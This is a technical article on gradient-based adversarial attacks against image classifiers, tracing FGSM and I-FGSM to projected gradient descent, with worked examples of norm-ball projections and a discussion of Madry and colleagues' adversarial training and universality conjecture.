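# Projected gradient descent and variance-reduced gradient attacks as successors to I-FGSM

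## Adversarial examples and the first gradient sign attacks, 2014–2016

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a model mislabels a photograph after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers build adversarial examples largely to measure how easily a model fails. Gradient sign attacks build them by using the model to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, 2014), takes a single step, and its iterated form (I-FGSM, 2016) takes several small ones. Two methods later refined I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD, 2017) became the standard test for models whose weights the tester knows, and variance-reduced I-FGSM (vr-IGSM, 2018) targets models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

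### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to an input x. For an image, x is a list of pixel values, on a scale of 0–1 or 0–255 depending on the paper. A neural network computes a probability for each label, and the loss J(x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. Most papers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower J, and an attack changes x to raise J while the weights stay fixed. Both use the gradient of J, the list of its partial derivatives, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. This pair of passes is called a gradient evaluation and is the usual unit for comparing how much computation attacks need.

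The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. These norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If one of them shifts by 8 on the 0–255 scale, all three norms equal 8. If all of them shift by 8, the ℓ∞ norm is still 8, but the ℓ2 norm is about 4,143 and the ℓ1 norm is above two million. The inputs within distance ε of x form the norm ball around x. For ℓ∞ the ball is a box, so each pixel value can move within its own range regardless of the others.

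Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name, and they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Their method ran a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) several times for each image, which was slow. The gradient sign attacks turn the problem round. They fix the budget and look for the worst input inside it:

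maximise J(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, but optimises the loss instead because it changes smoothly with the input and so has a useful gradient, whereas the label changes abruptly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and solves the problem as stated. A targeted attack aims for a particular label y* and minimises J(x′, y*) under the same limit.

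Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it aims to fool. A transfer attack uses the gradients of a source model to build an example, then tries it on a different target model without querying the target beforehand. Transfer works because different networks share some of their mistakes. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset (pixels 0–1), Szegedy and colleagues built examples on one small network, with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel, and a second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the second network.

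An attack's success rate is the share of its adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. No practical attack is sure to find the maximum loss for a deep network, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower.

### FGSM: one step on a linearised loss

FGSM came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In a linear unit with weights w, a change η to the input shifts the output by wᵀη, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. If no input may move by more than ε, the largest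 shift comes from moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the output then moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale moves the output by 196 times the average weight magnitude.

The same reasoning applies to a deep network if one replaces the loss near x with its linear approximation:

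J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ηᵀg, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The first term is constant, so the attacker only has to make ηᵀg = η₁g₁ + … + ηₙgₙ as large as possible. Inside the ℓ∞ box each ηᵢ is free to take its own best value, and ηᵢgᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The sum then equals ε‖g‖₁, and the adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack requires one gradient evaluation. It uses only the signs of the derivatives, so a pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, η = εg/‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this variant the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

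The formula is exact for logistic regression because the loss depends on a single linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. With the same budget on all ten digits, a maxout network (a deeper, nonlinear model) misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is large, since it lets each pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white, but people can still read the digits.

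The linear approximation holds only near x and may fail at the edge of the box. Dong and colleagues attribute FGSM's limited white-box strength to this failure at larger distortions, where the single step "underfits" the model.

The gradient can also be a poor guide right next to x. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared an ordinary Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, with a version adversarially trained to resist examples from a one-step attack. A single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could reach on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was already low for the ordinary model, at 0.13, and fell to 0.02 after adversarial training. The gradients were larger on average than before, but they were a poor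 guide because the loss now curved sharply around the data points. As a result, one-step examples made on the adversarially trained model itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those made on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% (ε = 16/256, pixels 0–1).

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows the same breakdown in a network while it trains on FGSM examples. The alignment between gradients at different points of the ℓ∞ ball dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

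### I-FGSM: many small steps

If the gradient is a reliable guide only over short distances, the natural remedy is to move a short way, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method". Other papers call it BIM, IGSM or I-FGSM:

x′₀ = x

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)) }

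Clip treats each pixel value separately. If a value is more than ε from the original, Clip sets it back to the edge of the permitted range, and it does the same for values below 0 or above 255. For an ℓ∞ ball, this amounts to projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it.

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 on the 0–255 scale, the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. A pixel needs ε steps in one direction to reach the edge of the box, so the rule leaves a few extra steps for pixels whose gradient changes sign on the way. They chose the rule heuristically, to reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable. A common alternative sets α = ε/T for T steps, so the example cannot leave the box. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial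 Transferability on Image Classification*, use 10 steps of 1.6/255 for ε = 16/255, with pixels scaled to 0–1.

The same paper by Kurakin and colleagues includes a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. The targeted method picks the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability for an image, then changes the image in small steps that lower the loss for that label.

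Iterated attacks were stronger than one-step attacks in the white-box setting. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM reduced Inception v3's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess, to 31–37% for budgets (ε) from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At ε = 16, I-FGSM reduced accuracy to 25.9%, and the iterated least-likely class method reduced it to 0.7%. Adversarial training on one-step examples made the gap between one-step and iterated attacks much wider. It raised accuracy against the one-step least-likely class attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy against the iterated version rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and accuracy against I-FGSM fell to 23.2%.

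### Iterated examples travel badly

The first sign of a drawback to iterated attacks came when Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the same Inception v3. At ε = 16, the share of adversarial images that the model classified correctly again was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for I-FGSM and 72.2% for the least-likely class method. They then repeated the test with images that had fooled the model with high confidence before printing, which one would expect to be more robust. The share fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for I-FGSM. They attributed the rise to the fine adjustments between pixels that iterated attacks use to reach high confidence, which printing and photography wipe out. Each experiment used only 102 images, so individual percentages are rough, but the order of the three methods was the same at every ε they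 tried.

Photographing an adversarial example changes the image but not the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tested transfer between models, using 1,000 images for each pair. The table gives top-1 results at ε = 16 (on a 0–255 pixel scale) for examples made on one Inception v3. The second Inception v3 had the same architecture but a different random initialisation.

| Share misclassified (%) | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterated least-likely class |
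|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, all images | 65 | 78 | 100 |
| Second Inception v3, all images | 52 | 51 | 32 |
| Second Inception v3, only examples that fooled the source | 56 | 46 | 13 |
| Inception v4, all images | 45 | 42 | 27 |
| Inception v4, only examples that fooled the source | 47 | 33 | 9 |

The least-likely class method always fooled its source model but was the worst at fooling other models. Whether FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues stressed the filtered figures, which count only images that fooled the source model and put FGSM ahead by 10 points or more. But FGSM fools fewer images on the source, and those are probably the easier ones, so filtering inflates its score. Over all images, the gap for the second Inception v3 is a single point, well within chance for a sample of this size. The gap is larger under the stricter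 top-5 measure, which counts an error only if the true label is missing from the model's five best guesses, with 28% for FGSM against 17% for I-FGSM. The unfiltered figures also include the images that these models get wrong without any attack, roughly a fifth of the total, so the least-likely class method achieved very little on other models.

Later measurements mostly agree with Kurakin's finding that I-FGSM transfers less well than FGSM, but there are exceptions. Using Inception v3 as the source, Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM fooled the source model every time and FGSM 72.3% of the time, but against Inception v4, FGSM succeeded more often, 28.2% to 22.8%. When they used v4 as the source and v3 as the target, I-FGSM was slightly ahead, 35.8% to 32.7%. A result contrary to Kurakin's also appeared in the 2018 work that introduced variance-reduced gradients. The 2026 benchmark by Wang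 and colleagues fits Kurakin's finding. With ResNet-50 as the source, I-FGSM fooled the source model 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%, but against VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded 36.5% of the time and FGSM 54.6%.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model, and that the poor transfer of iterated attacks gave adversarially trained models some indirect protection. Tramèr and colleagues later contradicted the second conclusion by showing that one-step examples made on other networks could fool an adversarially trained model, as the 36.3% error rate above illustrates.

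I-FGSM thus had two weaknesses, which later work addressed separately. It always starts from x, so repeated runs on the same model end at the same point, even if a better maximum lies elsewhere in the ball. Where the loss is sharply curved around x, the first gradient may also point in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues found that a small random step before computing the gradient made even a one-step attack considerably stronger.

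The other weakness is overfitting to the source model. Kurakin and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation for the poor transfer but did not test it. Dong and colleagues argued more specifically that I-FGSM greedily follows the gradient at each step and falls into poor local maxima specific to the source model. If so, more steps should not help against other models, and they do not seem to. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that I-FGSM transferred less well between models that combine sound and video as the number of steps grew. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a similar decline for MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM with momentum, whose steps follow a running sum of normalised gradients. With ResNet-50 as the source, increasing the number of steps from 10 to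 300 lowered its success rate against Inception v3 from 34.5% to 30.4%.

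## How the step and the projection onto a norm ball work

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts each run at a random point in the norm ball instead of I-FGSM's fixed starting point, so several runs can search different parts of the ball. The rest of the method comes from general optimisation, where people use PGD when the solution must stay inside a given set. Each iteration moves along the gradient and, if that leaves the set, returns to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose PGD for attacking neural networks because it was already the standard method for large constrained problems. The name refers to minimisation, but it also fits an attack, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

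### The loop

Let S be the set of permitted inputs, meaning the points of the norm ball around x whose pixel values are all valid. The attacker chooses a step length α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R, then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point x₀ from S.
2. Compute the gradient gₜ = ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y).
3. Move a distance α in the steepest direction s(gₜ), to uₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · s(gₜ).
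4. Project the result onto S, so that xₜ₊₁ = P(uₜ₊₁) is the point of S nearest to uₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run has taken T steps.
6. Start again from a new random point until there have been R runs, and keep the example with the highest loss.

An attack with R runs of T steps each requires R × T gradient evaluations. When researchers measure robust accuracy with restarts, they count an image as misclassified if the attack succeeds in any run.

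For an ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues draw the starting point uniformly by adding an independent random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. Clipping then brings any value below black or above white back into the valid range.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, write the same loop in terms of the change δ = x′ − x. This centres the ball at zero and shortens the projection formulas. The loop is the same for every norm except for the steepest direction s and the projection P.

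### The steepest step in each norm

A small move d from the current point raises the loss by about gᵀd. The steepest step is the move that maximizes gᵀd among those of length at most α in the chosen norm.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the step is the FGSM step with α in place of ε, so d = α · sign(g) and the linearised loss rises by α‖g‖₁.

Under ℓ2, gᵀd equals ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g and the move d. This is largest when g and d point the same way, so d = αg/‖g‖₂ and the rise is α‖g‖₂.

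Under ℓ1, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most α. Changing coordinate i in the direction of gᵢ's sign raises the loss by |gᵢ| per unit, so the loss rises most when the attacker puts the entire change into the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|. The increase is then α times that largest value.

For a gradient of (6, −3, 2) and a step length of 0.07, with pixels on a 0–1 scale, the ℓ∞ step is (0.07, −0.07, 0.07), the ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) and the ℓ1 step is (0.07, 0, 0). The linearised loss rises by 0.77, 0.49 and 0.42 respectively. The ℓ∞ step raises it most because it moves furthest in total, so the three figures do not show which norm is best.

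Each of the three steps covers a fixed distance, whatever the overall size of the gradient. The textbook form of PGD moves by αg instead, so a large gradient produces a long step. This can be a problem when attacking neural networks, because the cross-entropy gradient can be close to zero when a model is almost certain of the true label, and the attack would barely move. Dong and colleagues also noticed that the size of the gradient varied between iterations of the same attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that using the sign makes the step length easier to choose. With a sign step, α is the amount by which each pixel value changes.

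The exact ℓ1 step changes only one pixel value at a time, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, note that this works badly when the attack is limited to few steps. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, instead moves the k coordinates with the largest derivatives by equal amounts. On CIFAR-10, k defaults to 1% of the values, or about 31.

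Croce and Hein partly justified this shortcut by the limits on pixel values. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so changing one coordinate often cannot use the whole budget. The steepest valid step from x therefore pushes the coordinate with the largest derivative to the end of its range, then does the same with the next largest, and continues until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 coordinates. Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives an average of about 24.7.

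The number of coordinates changed per step has a large effect on the result. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE for 100 steps on 12 CIFAR-10 models with five values of k, the share of coordinates changed per step. The default of 1% gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. For a model trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, measured robust accuracy was 47.0% with k at 0.1%, 32.3% at 1% and 65.2% at 10%. Testing only at 10% would have made this model look about twice as robust as testing at the default.

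### Projection in each norm

The "nearest" point in a projection is the one at the smallest straight-line distance, whatever norm defines the ball:

P(u) = the point z in S that minimises ‖u − z‖₂

A point already inside the set stays where it is. For a point outside, the calculation depends on the shape of the ball.

Projection onto an **ℓ∞ ball** clips each coordinate, as I-FGSM does. The squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the ball limits each coordinate separately, so minimising each term alone minimises the sum.

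The table shows one iteration for three pixels, with ε = 0.10, α = 0.04 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ball's upper limit for the second pixel is 1.07, but a valid pixel value cannot exceed 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Permitted range | 0.40–0.60 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Random start | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | + | − |
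| After the step | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| After projection | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Pixels 1 and 3 overshoot their ranges, so projection moves them back to the edge, while pixel 2 keeps its full step. If the gradient signs stay the same, the next step gives (0.64, 1.03, 0.06), which projection turns into (0.60, 1.00, 0.10). The example is now at a corner of the permitted box and will stay there unless the gradient changes sign in at least one coordinate. Clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel's move but cannot reverse it, because the pixel was within its range before the step.

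An ℓ2 ball is round, so its nearest point to u lies on the straight line from u to the centre. If ‖δ‖₂ is larger than ε, projection multiplies every coordinate of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, the change (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so projecting it onto a ball of radius 0.25 halves both coordinates and gives (0.15, 0.20). Clipping each coordinate at 0.25 would give (0.25, 0.25), which has length about 0.35 and is still outside the ball.

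Under ℓ2, unlike ℓ∞, increasing the change to one pixel can cause the projection to shrink the change to another. Suppose the change is (0.15, 0.20), at the edge of a ball of radius 0.25, and the next step adds 0.10 to the first coordinate only. The result, (0.25, 0.20), lies outside the ball, so the projection rescales it to about (0.195, 0.156). The second coordinate loses more than a fifth of its change, although the step did not alter it.

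**ℓ1: subtract a threshold.** For an ℓ1 ball, projection reduces every absolute change by the same amount λ and sets to zero any change smaller than λ:

δᵢ becomes sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0)

This operation is called soft thresholding. It follows from minimising the squared distance under a limit on the sum of absolute changes. At the optimum, shrinking any nonzero coordinate slightly further must increase the squared distance at the same rate. That rate is proportional to the amount already removed, so every coordinate that remains nonzero must have shrunk by the same amount.

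λ must make the remaining absolute changes add up to ε. Take the change (0.6, 0.3, 0.05) and a radius ε of 0.5. The absolute changes add up to 0.95, which is 0.45 too much. Splitting the excess equally among the three coordinates would take 0.15 from each, but the third is only 0.05, so it drops to zero. The other two add up to 0.9 and must shrink by a total of 0.4, so λ = 0.2. The projection is (0.4, 0.1, 0).

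Rescaling this change to about (0.316, 0.158, 0.026) would also bring it into the ball, but would move it by 0.32, compared with 0.29 for soft thresholding. Soft thresholding also sets small changes to zero, so ℓ1 attacks tend to alter few pixels. An algorithm can find λ in O(d log d) time by sorting the absolute changes, where d is the number of pixel values.

### The pixel range

An adversarial image must also have valid pixel values, so the permitted set S is the overlap between the ball and the pixel range. Under ℓ∞ this adds no difficulty. The ball limits pixel i to values between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and the pixel range limits it to values between 0 and 1. Together they form a single interval for each pixel, so S is a smaller box and clipping is still the exact projection. Kurakin and colleagues put both limits into one formula for I-FGSM, using the 0–255 scale:

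Clip(x′ᵢ) = min{ 255, xᵢ + ε, max{ 0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ } }

With the other two norms, the usual shortcut is to project onto the ball and then clip to the pixel range. Because the original pixel values are valid, clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value, so the image stays in the ball. The result is therefore always permitted, but it is generally not the nearest permitted point.

Projecting onto the ℓ2 ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range does not always give the exact projection onto the set that satisfies both constraints. Suppose the original pixels are (0.9, 0.5), so the first can rise by only 0.10. Projection onto a ball of radius 0.25 reduces the change (0.3, 0.4) to (0.15, 0.20), and clipping then cuts it to (0.10, 0.20), which has a length of about 0.224. The exact projection changes the second pixel more, for a change of about (0.10, 0.229), which has the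 full length of 0.25.

Projecting and then clipping can leave more of the budget unused in ℓ1. If the original pixels are (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), the first can rise by only 0.2. Projecting the change (0.6, 0.3, 0.05) onto the ball of radius 0.5 gives (0.4, 0.1, 0), and clipping reduces this to (0.2, 0.1, 0), which uses only 0.3 of the 0.5 available. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range is (0.2, 0.275, 0.025), which uses all of it. The first method falls short because soft thresholding shrinks the second and third changes to allow a change of 0.4 in the first pixel, which clipping then cuts to 0.2.

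Croce and Hein worked out how to compute the exact projection for ℓ1. Let γᵢ be the room that pixel i has in the direction of its change, so γᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for an increase and γᵢ = xᵢ for a decrease. Each absolute change then becomes

max{ 0, min( |δᵢ| − λ, γᵢ ) }

If clipping alone brings the total within ε, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the value at which the new changes add up to ε. As λ rises, the total falls piecewise linearly, and its slope can change only where λ equals |δᵢ| or |δᵢ| − γᵢ for some pixel. The algorithm sorts these values, finds the segment on which the total reaches ε and solves for λ there. The running time is again of order d log d, so the exact projection takes little more time than the shortcut. In Croce and Hein's timings, 100 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about 25 seconds with SLIDE and 27 seconds with their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, which projects exactly.

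They also proved that the shortcut never ends further from x in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it ends strictly closer. This matters because the points with the highest loss probably lie on the boundary of S. In a simulation with random images and steps, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ℓ1 ball. The shortcut landed far inside it when a step changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE changes 31 by default.

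To measure how much this weakens an attack, Croce and Hein ran several ℓ1 versions of PGD with both projections on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images, 100 steps and ε = 12. Exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for two existing versions, SLIDE and one by Maini, Wong and Kolter, and larger for ℓ1-APGD.

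Comparisons between complete attacks show bigger gaps. On the model trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under ℓ1-APGD. But ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step length and the number of coordinates it changes, and it searches larger balls before the final one, so the projection can account for only part of the 5.2-point difference.

The problem is most serious in ℓ1 because ℓ1 budgets are large compared with the pixel range. Croce and Hein list typical CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 could turn 12 values from fully dark to fully bright. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by only about 0.009, so most pixels stay well within their range. The shortcut may work less well on images with many pixels that are already black or white, such as MNIST digits,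 because those pixels can change in only one direction.

### The difference between I-FGSM and PGD

For the ℓ∞ norm, clipping each pixel is the projection onto the ball. Dbouk and Shanbhag obtain the clipping formula directly from the general PGD update by choosing this norm. The common description that I-FGSM clips while PGD projects is therefore mistaken for ℓ∞. Tuna, Catak and Eskil write in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) that PGD, unlike I-FGSM, projects the example back onto the ball "instead of clipping", and they repeat this in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (2021). The distinction would make sense for ℓ2 or ℓ1, where clipping and projection differ, but I-FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

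Both papers also give a formula for I-FGSM that differs from the original. It clips a single step and adds it to x, whereas Kurakin and colleagues add the step to the current example and clip the result. Taken literally, the formula in the two papers could never move a pixel more than α from its original value, even after many steps. This is probably a notation error, but it makes the two attacks look less alike than they are.

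Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD on the negative loss. Yu, Yu and Li (2019) follow them in *AuxBlocks* and use the name PGD for I-FGSM throughout. The name is correct for the ℓ∞ update, but it obscures the difference in starting point. If ℓ∞ PGD starts at x and runs once with the same step length, it produces exactly the same sequence of images as I-FGSM. However, PGD usually starts at a random point, can restart from others, and extends to norms other than ℓ∞.

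The two attacks also tend to use different step lengths, which determine whether the projection has any effect. The table compares four settings. "Total movement" is the number of steps times the step length, which is the furthest a pixel could move without projection.

| Attack | Pixel scale | ε | Start | Steps | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues | 0–255 | 8 | x | 10 of 1 | 10 |
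| I-FGSM with α = ε/T | 0–255 | 16 | x | 10 of 1.6 | 16 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0–255 | 8 | random | 7 of 2 | 14 |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0–1 | 0.3 | random | 40 of 0.01 | 0.4 |

Dong and colleagues treat setting α = ε/T as an alternative to clipping. If each step has length α in the chosen norm, then after t of the T steps the example is at most tα ≤ Tα = ε from its starting point x. Projection onto the ball therefore changes nothing, although the attacker must still keep pixel values valid.

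With this choice, a pixel reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If there are ten steps, a single reversal leaves the pixel at 80% of the budget, because the reversed step cancels another. At ε = 8, the original I-FGSM takes two more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge, and those two may need projection.

Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of 2 could move a pixel 14 units from its starting point, so projection is needed to keep the change within the budget of 8. Because of the random start, projection can take effect from the first step. The initial change to each pixel is drawn uniformly between −8 and 8, so a first step of +2 exceeds the budget if the initial change was above 6, which happens for one pixel in eight on average. A first step of −2 exceeds it equally often, when the initial change was below −6.

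A random start can also double the distance a pixel must travel to reach an edge of the ball, from ε when it starts at x to 2ε when it starts at the opposite edge. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout, its chance of reaching the edge it is moving towards is Tα/(2ε), up to a maximum of 1. This is 87.5% for the seven steps on CIFAR-10 and about 67% for the 40 steps on MNIST. With α = ε/T it is only 50%, and some pixels can now leave the ball, so the attack needs projection again. Adding a random start to I-FGSM without longer or additional steps would therefore leave many pixels short of the edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2 for their hardest test, enough for a pixel to cross its whole range more than twice.

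## PGD as the standard first-order attack, 2017–2018

PGD became the standard white-box test because Mądry and colleagues argued that it finds about as high a loss as any first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand other first-order attacks too. The update alone does not explain PGD's adoption, since for ℓ∞ it takes the same steps as I-FGSM.

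### Attack and training as one problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over inputs and their labels, and Δ is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. Problems of this min-max form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

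Earlier methods fit the same formula. Training on FGSM examples, for instance, replaces the inner maximum with a one-step approximation.

The formula also defines what a robust model is. If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true label keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that input. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness only if PGD gets close to the true maximum.

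### Danskin's theorem

Training needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Mądry and colleagues run PGD on each training image, treat the resulting δ as fixed and take an ordinary training step on x + δ. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the inner maximum for one input. If Δ is closed and bounded and the gradient of the loss is continuous, then φ changes in a direction h at the rate

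φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of hᵀ∇J(θ, x + δ*, y)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and δ* ranges over every change that attains the inner maximum. If only one change attains it, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply the gradient of the loss at that δ*.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Both put kinks in the loss, where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training should never hit in practice. PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem requires a global one. They answer that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the training step lowers the worst loss in that region, but this argument does not cover the rest of the ball.

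They also misapplied the theorem, claiming as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, even if several maximisers exist. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give one that is easy to check by hand. Its loss is θδ, with a single weight θ and a change δ between −1 and 1. The inner maximum is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ attains it. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and training lowers θ, say to −0.1. The inner maximum then rises from 0 to 0.1, because δ = −1 has become the best attack. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises φ, but moving the other way may not lower it, because a different δ can become the maximiser.

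It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can cause the same problem when training steps have finite size. Cevher's plots also show that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly different points. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on a corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling layer), a result they say current theory cannot explain. The case for PGD training therefore rests on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

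### The restart experiments

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima inside the ball, which could make the inner problem hard to solve. To examine these maxima, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image. They did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps.

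They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 10⁵ random points around each one, running it until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

The maxima found by the runs were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For an MNIST digit with ε = 0.3, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.9, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The angles between them were close to 90°. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that followed only that gradient would not have found them.

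The million runs covered only ten images. They also all used PGD, so anything that prevents PGD from increasing the loss would affect every run. Close agreement between runs therefore shows that PGD is consistent, but not that it gets near the maximum loss.

### The universality conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They reasoned that if PGD reaches nearly the same loss from any starting point, another gradient method will probably end at one of the many similar maxima. A model trained until PGD finds only low losses should then resist all first-order attacks. Since most optimisation in machine learning is first-order, they expected such a model to resist the attacks then in use.

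Madry et al. compared their focus on first-order attackers with cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with limited computation. They limited the attacker's method instead, and acknowledged that the computational complexity of such problems was not well understood. They had no proof, so their phrase "guaranteed robustness" was too strong.

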